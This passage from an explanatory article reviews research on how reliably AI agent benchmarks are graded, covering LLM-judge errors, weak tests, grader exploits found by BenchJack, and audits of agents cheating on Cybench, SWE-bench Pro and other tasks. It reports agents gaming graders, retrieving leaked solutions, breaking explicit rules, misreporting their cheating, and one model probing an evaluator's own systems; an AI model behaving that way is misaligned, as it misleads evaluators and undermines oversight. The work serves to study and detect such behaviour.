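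Rosset and colleagues attribute their verifier's advantage to its design, but their other experiments suggest that the model matters too. With GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier reached a kappa of 0.53 on the in-house runs, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge using the same model, but it still passed 36% of failed runs. With OpenAI's o3, it passed 7% of failed runs and failed 20% of successful ones. The new design improved kappa whichever model it used, but false passes became rare only with a strong model.

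### Labels before and after reading the verdict

Both kappa figures probably make the verifier look better than it is. Its designer refined it over 32 experiments by measuring agreement on the in-house runs, and the 0.64 comes from those same runs.

The Browserbase figure has a different weakness. Annotators first labelled each run without seeing the verifier's verdict, then read its reasoning and could revise their labels. The kappa of 0.58 uses the revised labels. Against the blind labels, kappa was 0.39, and the verifier failed 62% of the runs that people had passed. Its false positive rate was still only 5%, so the finding that it rarely passes a failed run does not depend on the revised labels.

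After reading the verdicts, annotators changed about 17% of their outcome labels, and 31 of the 34 changes went from success to failure. The published error rates imply that annotators counted about 30 of the 106 runs as successes before reading the verdicts and about 17 afterwards. The agent's human-labeled success rate on the same runs fell from roughly 28% to 16%.

Some of the changes corrected real oversights. One task was to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator gave the agent credit for choosing the right filters, then learned from the verifier's reasoning that a cheaper car was visible in the results. Other changes may have come from annotators deferring to a confidently worded explanation, and the experiment cannot separate these from real corrections. Before reading the verdicts, annotators agreed with each other on 79.6% of runs,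 with a kappa of 0.57. The paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other therefore holds only for the revised labels, not the blind ones.

### Published scores under a stricter judge

Rosset and colleagues also used the Universal Verifier to regrade runs from three benchmarks, each of which has its own LLM judge.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success rate, benchmark's judge | Success rate, Universal Verifier |
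|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 39.9% |

The benchmarks' judges passed 23% to 72% of the runs that the verifier failed, and failed 1% to 24% of the runs that it passed. The difference between the judges' and the verifier's success rates also depended on the agent. On WebVoyager, GPT-5 was 16 points ahead of Fara-7B according to the benchmark's judge but 33 points ahead according to the verifier.

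The verifier's success rates are probably too low, since it fails many runs that people pass, and the true rates likely lie between the two columns. The verifier's measured error rates are not enough to work out where. Correcting GPT-5's 71.0% on WebVoyager with the error rates from the in-house runs would give a success rate above 100%, which suggests that the verifier wrongly fails fewer of GPT-5's runs than of Fara-7B's.

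Two graders can report the same success rate and still disagree on individual runs. On WebTailBench, Fara-7B's success rate was 39.6% under both the benchmark's judge and the verifier's process score. The two disagreed on 24% of the runs, but their disagreements cancelled out in the total.

### Small errors on items, larger errors on answers

A judge can look much more accurate on the parts of a task than on the whole task. In *VADE*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) generated analysis tasks in finance, law and other professions, each with a list of items that a correct answer must satisfy. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 graded every answer item by item, and a third judge settled their disagreements. To check the rulings, two reviewers, one with a background in finance and one in law, graded 60 answers without seeing how the judges had ruled. The judges had ultimately passed half of these answers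 and failed the other half.

The judges and human reviewers agreed on 96.7% of 632 items (kappa 0.77) and on 81.7% of whole answers (kappa 0.63). The reviewers failed six of the 30 answers that the judges had passed, so one in five of the judges' passes was wrong by the human standard. The reviewers also passed five of the 30 answers that the judges had failed.

Agreement was lower on whole answers than on single items because an answer had to pass every item to pass. Answers had about 10.5 graded items on average. If disagreements fell on items at random, the chance of agreeing on every item would be 0.967^10.5, or about 70%. Agreement on whole answers was higher than that because several disagreements can fall on the same answer, and an answer that fails one item fails regardless of the others.

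These errors don't necessarily inflate the overall success rate. Across the six models in the main comparison, the judge passed about 40% of finance and law answers. If its error rates on the 60 reviewed answers held across all of them, reviewers would pass about 42%. The false passes and false fails would nearly cancel, even though a fifth of the passes were wrong. This is a rough estimate because each group had only 30 answers.

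### What the final reply leaves out

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured how much a judge misses when it sees only the user's request and the agent's final reply. In a simulated customer-support desk, a script handled 100 requests correctly. Mohammadi then created 300 faulty runs by changing one thing in a correct run each time, such as removing the eligibility check before a refund. Because Mohammadi inserted the faults, the experiment needed no human labels.

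A judge built on Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, passed 39% of the faulty runs when it saw only the request and the reply. It also failed 33% of the correct runs. Most of the 61% of faults it appeared to catch were not real detections. In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the reply was identical to the reply in a correct run, so whenever the judge flagged one of these faults, it flagged the correct run too.

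When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it caught all 200 of these hidden faults and failed none of the 100 correct runs. The instructions mattered as well as the evidence, because in a later experiment a version that saw every step but was told to assess only the reply caught 69% of the hidden faults.

Even when checking each step, the judge often missed false statements in the agent's reply. It passed 41 of 50 runs in which the agent followed the procedure correctly but ended with a false statement, such as saying it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record.

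The step-by-step judge also did worse on faults that Mohammadi had not inserted. Qwen2.5-14B handled 60 requests itself, and a rule checker found faults in 13 of the runs. The step-by-step judge passed seven of those 13. In all seven, the agent had looked up the order and sent a reply that sounded as if the problem was resolved, but it had not taken the required action. The judge that saw only the reply passed two of the 13, but it also failed 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had accepted. The step-by-step judge failed four of those 47.

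Even a much stronger model could not find a skipped eligibility check in a reply that does not reveal it.

### Judges that rarely pass a failure

In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) achieved much closer agreement between a judge and people. They built 65 artificial websites and 369 tasks, and had Gemini 3.5 Flash grade each required step using a rubric, screenshots and the server's request log. To check the judge, a human labelled 120 runs by ten agents without seeing its verdicts. With the sample weighted to represent all 3,759 runs, the judge matched the human on 92.2% of task outcomes (kappa 0.84). Two humans agreed on 93.2% of the runs where neither was unsure (kappa 0.86).

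Nearly all of the judge's errors were false fails. Based on the audit, it passed an estimated 0.5% of failed runs and failed about 17% of successful ones. At those rates, the judge would put the agents' combined success rate at 38% instead of 45%. The false-fail estimate is uncertain because most of it comes from three audited runs. In a separate test, the researchers cut human recordings short just before the last required step, and the judge wrongly passed six of 182.

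Agreement was slightly lower on single steps (89.6%) than on whole tasks, whereas Chen and colleagues found the reverse. Errors on individual items therefore do not always make the final verdict worse.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tests whether agents can recover from errors in long computer tasks, and its judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, was also too strict. Agents passed a task if they succeeded in at least one of three attempts. In a sample of 80 tasks, the judge passed none of the 60 that people had marked as failed, although with a sample of this size the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 5%. It failed five of the 20 tasks that people had marked as passed, which lowered the measured success rate from 25.0% to 18.8%. Four of these five errors involved EvoCUA-32B, the more successful of the two agents, and lowered its rate from 40.5% to 29.7%. The fifth lowered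 the other agent's rate from 11.6% to 9.3%.

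## Do tests and programmatic checks avoid the problem?

Tests and programmatic checks avoid only part of the problem. They don't depend on how an agent describes its work, so the false claims that misled LLM judges don't affect them. But a check covers only what its designers included, so work with other errors can still pass. When researchers wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified, the new tests rejected about a fifth of the leading agents' repairs that had previously passed. Programmatic checks also reject correct work, as the official rules did in Lù and colleagues' comparison.

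### Faults that Zhu and colleagues measured

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten agent benchmarks in 2025 and estimated how much particular faults changed the scores. In one of them, KernelBench, agents write kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. The benchmark runs each kernel on random inputs and compares the output with that of a reference program. The input values vary, but the shape and memory layout of the inputs stay the same, so a kernel that works for only one shape can pass. Zhu and colleagues rechecked a published set of kernels and found that the share graded as correct was about 31 percentage points too high.

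On τ-bench's deliberately impossible tasks, empty responses got credit because the grader passes any run that leaves the database unchanged. These tasks make up 38% of the airline portion but only 6% of the retail portion, so the fault affects retail scores much less. A program with no ability would score 38% on the airline portion, which the paper describes as a 38% overestimate. A capable agent's score may be inflated by less, because it can earn its passes on the same tasks by reading the fare rules and declining the request. The database check passes both kinds of run, so it doesn't show how many of a real agent's passes were unearned.

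Checks on text can be just as loose. In 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks, the grader checks only whether a passage from the database appears anywhere in the agent's reply, so an agent that printed the entire database would pass. WebArena combines text matching with an LLM judge. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary of the study, describes a WebArena task that asked how long a route would take. The agent answered "45 + 8 minutes" and passed, although the correct answer was 63 minutes. Zhu and colleagues estimate that such faults raised WebArena scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points.

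SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its test files where the agent could overwrite them. An agent that replaced them with tests that always pass would score 100% without doing any of the jobs. Zhu and colleagues showed that this was possible, but not that any agent had done it. For KernelBench, by contrast, they rechecked kernels that an AI system had produced.

OSWorld had a fault that lowered scores. Some of its checks find information on live websites by looking for named parts of the page, and the sites changed their layouts and addresses after the benchmark's release. When one site removed a label called "search-date", for example, the grader failed agents that had done the task correctly. Changes like this broke 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, and Zhu and colleagues report that the leading open-source agent's score on that section was 28 points too low. This is the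 largest loss the fault could cause, since 13 tasks are 28% of the section. The same 13 tasks are worth about 3.5 points across all 369 tasks in OSWorld.

### An audit before anyone uses the benchmark

Zhu and colleagues based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on these faults and others reported in earlier studies. Developers can work through its 43 items, grouped into three parts, before releasing a benchmark.

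The checklist's part on task validity covers whether an agent can succeed only if it has the ability being tested. Developers have to confirm that nothing from one task remains when the next begins, that the agent can't reach the answers, and that the environment won't change after release. The checklist also recommends writing an automatic solver, a program that completes each task to prove it is possible, and looking into odd results in trial runs. If agents fail easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on the hard ones, there may be a shortcut.

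Outcome validity means that a pass indicates success, and how developers should check for it depends on the grader. If the grader matches text, they should check that it accepts equivalent wording and rejects a reply that lists every possible answer. If it runs tests, they should measure how much of the code the tests exercise. A state check should accept every correct final state and also look at things the agent had no reason to change, such as other files. Developers who use an LLM judge should provide evidence of its accuracy.

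Under the last part of the checklist, which covers reporting, developers should disclose any faults that are impractical to remove, estimate their effect and give the statistical uncertainty of the results.

Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults in task validity, and seven had faults in outcome validity. None met every reporting item, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design. Faults were common in these popular benchmarks, but the counts do not measure how much each fault changed a score. They also describe the benchmarks as of 2025, and developers may have repaired some since.

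The paper's example of a repair is CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security holes in web applications. In one type of attack, the attacker tells a database to pause under certain conditions and infers its contents from the delay. The grader searched the database's log for the pause command but didn't check that the database had run it. An agent could pass by including the command anywhere in its request, which raised measured performance by 32.5 points. In another type, the attacker has to make the application contact a forbidden server. Agents passed so consistently in trial runs that the researchers suspected a fault, and they found that an agent could contact the server directly. Blocking direct contact lowered success rates by 10%.

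Zhu and colleagues summarise the result as a 33-point cut in overestimation, which seems to refer to the pause-command repair alone. Security experts confirmed the improvement. Zhu also led the development of CVE-Bench, so the case shows what the checklist can do for people who already know the code, and an outside auditor might find fewer problems with it.

### Stronger tests for SWE-bench

SWE-bench takes its tests from the software projects. A project's developers wrote them to check one repair, the reference repair, and not to catch every wrong alternative. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the plotting library seaborn, where the task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. The original test covers only the case where the x and y values are both missing. An IBM agent's repair passed this test but produced an error when only an x value was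 missing.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o write additional tests and ran them on both the reference repair and the agents' repairs. When an agent's repair and the reference repair gave different results, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests had been too weak. They found weak tests in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, and in 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had hired 93 professional developers to vet the tasks for SWE-bench Verified, but they missed these weak tests.

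In total, 345 wrong repairs had passed, 176 on SWE-bench Lite and 169 on SWE-bench Verified. Weak tests explain only some of these. The program SWE-bench uses to read test results from a log misread the names of many tests, for instance when an entry ran over two lines. On SWE-bench Verified, the new tests exposed 92 wrong repairs and correcting the program exposed 79, with a small overlap.

After the corrections, 18 of the 44 agents on the SWE-bench Lite leaderboard changed rank, as did 11 of the 45 on SWE-bench Verified. The scores changed much less. The leading agent on SWE-bench Verified fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying it with the second-place agent. Many agents were within a point of each other, so a few rejected repairs were enough to reorder them.

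*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found a much larger problem. The researchers first generated tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests never ran. They then asked a language model for plausible but wrong repairs, and whenever one passed, they added a test to reject it. They ran the expanded tests on 11,041 repairs that had passed the original tests, all from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in December 2025.

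| Tests added | Tasks where a passing repair now fails | Repairs rejected | Average fall in score | Agents that changed rank | Rank correlation with old leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 | 105 (1.0%) | 0.7 points | 24 | 0.98 |
| SWE-ABS, leaving out 53 doubtful tasks | 206 | 1,683 (15.2%) | 11.2 points | 25 | 0.86 |
| SWE-ABS, all tasks | 251 | 2,184 (19.8%) | 14.6 points | 30 | 0.82 |

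The leading agent fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place. The second-place agent lost only 12 points and took the lead. The table also shows why the number of changed ranks is a poor measure of damage. UTBoost's tests changed the rank of 24 of the 30 agents, but the order stayed nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.98.

The doubtful tasks reflect the main risk of this method, which is that new tests written with the reference repair at hand can reject a different repair that is just as good. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found the new tests too strict on 53. They corrected those tests by hand before calculating the figures in the last row. A reader who doesn't trust the corrections can use the middle row, where the average fall is still 11 points.

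They also examined 100 rejected repairs and sorted them by type of mistake. In 47 the logic was wrong, and 35 handled the main case but missed others. Some of the mistakes are minor. One task was to change how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. The original test used a text password, and 25 repairs that passed that test fail if the password is a number. The paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a project maintainer might accept such a repair or ask for a small change. A repair counted as wrong here behaves incorrectly in at least one case, but it may still be useful.

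SWE-bench Pro, a successor with harder tasks, did not have stricter tests. The leading agent had scored only 45.9% on it. On a sample of 150 of its tasks, the new tests lowered scores by 16.5 points on average. The sample included only tasks that at least one agent had passed, so the drop across the whole benchmark would be smaller.

### Tasks that no correct answer can pass

These studies looked for false passes, but the same benchmark can also have false fails. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 read the instructions, environment and grading code of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model reported a major fault, one that makes a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of all tasks and in 20.6% of those testing agents or tool use. In a typical example, the instructions call for searching a project's history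 with a program that isn't installed.

When the researchers removed the tasks with faults, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. This suggests that the faults were making agents fail tasks they would otherwise have passed. But removing hard tasks raises an average even if they have no faults, and the auditing model makes mistakes. Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had independently repaired 21 faults, and an audit with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 found 14 of them. Of the audit's 24 findings on the repaired tasks, 58% matched one of the repairs. Some of the others were probably real faults too, since the maintainers had not fixed everything.

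SWE-bench Verified therefore seems to have some tests that pass wrong repairs and others that fail correct ones. Neither study estimates the net effect. The 14.6-point average fall under the stricter tests measures only the false passes, so the corrected scores can't be taken as the agents' true success rates.

### Near-perfect scores without any work

An agent can score highly without submitting a plausible repair if it can interfere with the grading. To test this, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's code, list its weaknesses and write a program that scores as highly as possible without doing the tasks. The program must run through the benchmark's official entry point and can use only the information and actions available to a model under test. The lead researcher, of the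 University of California, Berkeley, had published an earlier audit, *We Scored 100% on AI Benchmarks Without Solving a Single Problem*, in April 2026.

BenchJack produced working exploits for all ten benchmarks in the study, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench, OSWorld and WebArena. On nine of them, the exploits reached near-perfect scores. The exception was AgentBench, a collection of varied tasks, where the exploit worked on less than 90% of tasks. BenchJack also reported 219 separate flaws, which fall into eight classes:

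- The agent and the grader share an environment.
- The agent can reach the correct answers.
- The grader runs the agent's output as code.
- An LLM judge can mistake the agent's output for instructions.
- Text matching is too loose.
- The scoring logic leaves out a necessary check.
- The grader trusts results that the agent could have written.
- The agent has permissions that the task doesn't require.

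The total of 219 flaws is a poor measure of how exploitable a benchmark is. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task is enough for a perfect score. In six of the ten benchmarks, the flaws behind the exploit were a shared environment, reliance on results that the agent could have written, or both.

A coding agent easily patched each benchmark so that the original exploit scored close to zero, but BenchJack found new exploits when it audited the patched versions. The share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds of patches and new audits, fewer than 10% of tasks were exploitable on each of the four, and WebArena and OSWorld had no exploitable tasks left.

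On other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, patches did not help much because the weakness was in the basic design. If the agent's code and the grader run in the same place, a developer has to rebuild part of the benchmark to separate them. A figure of zero means only that BenchJack no longer found an exploit, and a more capable attacker might still find one. A benchmark that resists exploits can also still grade inaccurately, for example by comparing an agent's work with an outdated web page.

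Every published score on a benchmark could be honest even if all of its tasks are exploitable. Wang, Li and colleagues gave BenchJack the benchmark's code and told it to look for weaknesses, whereas an agent in an ordinary evaluation is told to do the task and may never notice that the grader is vulnerable. Only the agents' trajectories could show whether published scores came from exploits. The audit does remove one reason to trust a high score, since the benchmark would have given the same score to an agent that had done nothing useful.

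### Cheap controls

Developers can detect some of these faults with little work. The simplest control is a do-nothing agent, which returns empty responses and changes nothing. It should fail every task, and the checklist that accompanies BenchJack recommends running it on all of them. On τ-bench, it would have passed the impossible airline tasks, exposing the fault before release. Leaving the database unchanged is part of the right outcome on those tasks, so the grader also needs to check something else, such as whether the agent tells the customer the change isn't possible.

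Running a known correct solution is the opposite control. If the solution fails, either the task is broken or the grader is too strict. Developers have to repeat this control when a task depends on something that can change. OSWorld's checks worked when its developers wrote them, and a later run of known solutions would have revealed the 13 broken tasks.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a fault that such controls can catch. The τ-bench grader works out what the database should look like after a task by resetting it and running the reference solution. It doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. This is harmless in τ-bench's own software, which never reads the database again. But Chen's harness graded each run a second time after the session had ended, when the database held the reference solution's results, so the grader compared the reference solution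 with itself.

The database check passed 4,194 of 4,320 runs. When Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database, only 2,883 passed. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents lost between 24 and 34 percentage points, and a different agent ranked first. Chen does not claim that other people's τ-bench scores are too high, because the fault came from how the new harness used the grader. Testing an agent that does nothing would have revealed the fault immediately, because its runs would also have passed the database check.

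Chen proposes several other controls. A run that states the required answer without making the required changes should fail, and an accepted alternative spelling should pass. Grading a run should not alter the database, grading it twice should give the same verdict, and the grading order should not matter. To test the controls, Chen introduced seven kinds of fault into graders. The controls detected all seven kinds, and 54 of the 57 cases, without raising a false alarm on the repaired grader. They did not work on a second, independently built benchmark, so developers may have to adapt them.

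A language model can also check the tasks for faults before release. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* compares Wang, Bianchi and colleagues' auditing system with BenchGuard, the tool presented in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026). On a set of bioinformatics tasks with 24 known faults, their system found 15 and BenchGuard found 13, both using Claude Opus 4.6. Such an audit can point a developer to many of the faults, but a benchmark with a clean report may still have some.

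Weak tests are harder to detect. On SWE-bench, an empty repair fails and the reference repair passes, so running a do-nothing agent or a known solution would not reveal that the tests also accept wrong repairs. To detect that, a developer needs wrong solutions that look right, like those Yu, Cao and colleagues generated. Their method cost $4.98 for each task whose tests it strengthened, or about $1,250 for the 251 such tasks in SWE-bench Verified. That excludes the time the researchers spent inspecting all 500 tasks, which is how they found the 53 where the new tests were too strict.

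## How often do agents get credit by cheating?

Audits have found cheating in 3% to 63% of the runs that agents passed. The rate depends on the task, what the instructions forbid and what the auditor counts as cheating. A score can overstate an agent's ability by less than this rate, because agents sometimes cheat on tasks they could have done properly.

Cheating raises a published score only if it produces a pass that nobody removes before publication. Many agents that look for a leaked answer never find one, and a tester who reads the trajectories can discard cheated passes. For example, an agent could try to cheat in a third of its runs and get credit for it in a sixth of its runs, and its published score would still be accurate if the tester discarded those passes.

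### Shortcuts on security puzzles

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) measured both how often agents tried to cheat and how often they got credit for it. The researchers, who work at the security company Dreadnode, used 23 medium-difficulty puzzles from the benchmark Cybench. In each puzzle, the agent has to find a hidden string of text, usually by exploiting a weakness in a program or a cipher. The agents could run programs and search the web.

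Each of 22 models tried all 23 puzzles once under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. The researchers audited every run but excluded Grok 4.20's 23 runs under one set of instructions from the analysis, because the model mostly stopped without doing anything.

The researchers counted two kinds of cheating: searching the web for a published solution to the puzzle, and looking for the answer in the test environment. Looking up a general technique did not count. A judge built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every transcript, but in early trials it had missed cheating in transcripts longer than 100 messages, so they added a program that flagged suspicious searches and commands. The judge reconsidered any run on which it and the program disagreed, and a person settled the remaining cases.

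When given no instructions about cheating, the 22 models passed 210 of 506 runs (41.5%). The audit found cheating in 78 of those passes (37.1%). The other 132 passes give what the paper calls the solve rate, 26.1% of all runs. Agents also cheated in 89 runs that they failed, so they attempted to cheat in 167 of all runs (33.0%). DeepSeek-R1 was the only model that never tried to cheat, and it passed no runs.

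Some of the 78 passes may be legitimate, because the audit flagged any search that named the puzzle or its competition, even if the agent found no solution and then solved the puzzle itself. These agents also had no explicit rule against searching, so some readers may not call it cheating. Still, a pass that depends on a downloaded solution is weak evidence that an agent can find security flaws.

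### What agents did when told not to cheat

In the other two conditions, the instructions prohibited both kinds of shortcut. The milder version told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately. The stricter version listed the prohibited actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure, even if the agent's answer was correct.

| Instructions | Runs | Pass rate | Solve rate | Passes that involved cheating | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
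|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 506 | 41.5% | 26.1% | 78 (37.1%) | 33.0% |
| Mild | 483 | 42.2% | 36.0% | 30 (14.7%) | 18.6% |
| Strict | 506 | 36.6% | 34.4% | 11 (5.9%) | 8.5% |

The solve rate rose by eight to ten points when the instructions prohibited cheating, so agents could evidently solve some of the puzzles they had previously cheated on. Without instructions, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 puzzles and cheated on 11 of them. With the mild instructions, it passed 20 and cheated on none. GPT-5.4's score was inflated fivefold, the paper's most extreme figure, because only two of its ten passes were free of cheating. With the mild instructions, it passed nine puzzles without cheating.

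If the solve rates under instructions are close to what these agents can do without cheating, the original pass rate overstated their ability by six or seven points, not 15. The overstatement was larger if the audit missed some cheating, or if the agents remembered solutions from their training, which is possible because the puzzles come from competitions held between 2022 and 2024.

Results for single models are less certain because each model tried each puzzle only once per condition. When an agent did not cheat on a puzzle in either of two conditions, its result still changed 18.9% of the time. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance alone can move a model's score by about four puzzles out of 23. In an abridged version with the same title, Kouremetis (2026) says that the instructions backfired for four models, but in the full paper Kouremetis and colleagues attribute such increases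 to chance.

Strict instructions reduced some kinds of cheating but not others. Agents searched for solutions in 161 runs without instructions and in 25 with strict ones, but runs in which they looked for answers in the test environment rose from 15 to 20. Eight models still passed at least once by cheating under the strict instructions. In seven runs, the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

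Other experiments with instructions have had mixed results. Kouremetis and colleagues cite ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by violating the specification. Stricter wording reduced cheating on these tasks from over 85% to as little as 1%. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports results from a 2025 METR test in which a model cheated in 80% of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking the model to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended raised it to 95%.

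Agents that work together can also copy each other's shortcuts. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. One agent discovered a flaw in the grader, and knowledge of it spread through the group in 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated, and about a quarter reported the cheating. Testers can't treat cheated passes in such a group as independent, because a single discovery can produce many of them.

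### Why earlier audits found so little

Two earlier audits of Cybench runs made cheating look rare. CAISI found it in about 0.3% of logs. In April 2026, Stein, Brown and colleagues found it in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%.

The percentages have different denominators. CAISI's figure is a share of all logs. The nearest equivalent from Dreadnode is 78 cheated passes in 506 runs, or 15.4%, which is still about 50 times as high. The figure from Stein, Brown and colleagues is a share of successful runs, as is Dreadnode's 37.1%, which is about 11 times as high.

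Dreadnode's broader definition of cheating explains part of the difference. Stein, Brown and colleagues counted runs in which the agent solved the puzzle by using a public solution or overwriting tests. Dreadnode also counted fruitless searches and attempts to find answers in the test environment. Kouremetis and colleagues say they counted failed attempts too, but this can explain only the 33.0% figure, since the 37.1% figure includes only passes.

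Differences in instructions probably explain much of the remaining gap. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluations may include default instructions that discourage cheating. When they gave agents strict instructions, cheated passes made up 2.2% of all runs and 5.9% of passes, much closer to the earlier figures. The audits also covered different models, so it is unclear exactly how much each cause contributed.

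### Long tasks and known repairs

METR examined much longer tasks for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the figure as at least 16% of "apparently successful" runs. It adds that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it.

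The same number of cheated passes makes up a larger share of all passes when honest successes are rare. Suppose an agent passes two of 100 runs by cheating. Those two are about 4% of its passes if it also succeeds honestly 50 times, but about 17% if it succeeds honestly only ten times. A tester who measures cheating on easy tasks could therefore badly underestimate its effect on hard ones. The rate of cheating also varied by task in earlier METR results cited by Kouremetis and colleagues, from 0.7% of runs on a general set of tasks to over 30% on research engineering.

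The highest figure for credited cheating comes from software repair tasks. According to Rogero, the coding-tool company Cursor had a model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful runs the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Kouremetis and colleagues cite DeepSWE, another audit of the same benchmark, which flagged 18% to 25% of passes by Claude Opus models. The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because DeepSWE's covers solutions that agents found in a project's version history, while Cursor's covers known solutions from any source.

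Neither figure shows how many repairs the agents could have made without help. Dreadnode's agents solved more puzzles honestly when the instructions prohibited shortcuts, and the same may be true of software repairs.

### Attempts that reviewers caught

Frequent attempts to cheat do not necessarily affect published scores. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview. AISI defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or that the rules prohibit. Its security tasks require agents to break into simulated systems, so it has to distinguish permitted attacks from attacks on other targets, such as the software running the test.

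AISI used an LLM monitor to read the trajectories and label both whole runs and individual actions. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much cheating the monitor missed by using cases that people had already found. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

In one case, AISI accidentally set up a task that no agent could solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which triggered a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

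Asking models whether they had cheated was unreliable, and an auditor who relied on their answers would miss many attempts to cheat. The models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said the rules allowed it, which may have been a sincere misunderstanding.

The models' written reasoning was not much better as evidence, and often did not mention the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 controls how much reasoning it writes for each action, and it rarely wrote any for the action AISI classified as cheating. In other cases, a model's reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took it anyway. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

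Rogero cites a benchmark by Thaman in which the models' reasoning included an explicit rationale in 72% of cheating runs, though the models often presented the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving. An auditor looking for admissions of cheating could overlook such a rationale.

AISI's staff also review transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes. To the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in those results. AISI can say this only about cheating that its reviewers can recognise, and it expects detection to become harder as models improve. The review also delays results, and cheating can ruin an evaluation. AISI cites METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol as an example of an evaluation that cheating seriously affected.

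Developers disclose less about such checks. Kouremetis and colleagues read the system cards or technical reports of the seven companies whose models they tested. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI evaluate security skills, but none reported auditing those results for cheating. Anthropic had described Cybench as "saturated" because Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly every task. For Claude Opus 4.7, it removed cheated runs from its software engineering scores but did not report doing so for security tasks. Companies may run checks that they do not mention, so outsiders cannot tell from the missing disclosures whether the scores are inflated.

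### Does cheating increase with capability?

If more capable models get more undeserved passes, part of their apparent progress is false. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tries to cheat, and suggests that differences in training matter more. Kouremetis and colleagues also found no systematic relationship. However, they measured capability by the solve rate, which excludes any pass that involved cheating, so a capable model that cheats a lot will look weaker than it is.

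The number of puzzles a model solved under the strict instructions is a better guide to its ability. The six best models by that measure tried to cheat in 36% of their runs without instructions, compared with 32% for the other 16. But the top six passed 71% of the runs in which they tried to cheat, while the others passed only 36%. The top six therefore got credit for cheating in 25% of runs, about twice the 12% for the others.

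The stronger models did not necessarily gain more from cheating, because they would have passed more of those puzzles anyway. But the comparison shows why a flat rate of cheating attempts cannot rule out a false trend, because the number of undeserved passes can still grow if newer models are better at making a shortcut work.

*Chasing the Public Score* (2026) found a strong relationship between capability and cheating in a different setting. In each of its 34 tasks, a coding agent tries to improve a machine learning program over several rounds and can see the answers to a public test. A second, hidden test shows whether the agent raised its public score by copying those answers without improving the program.

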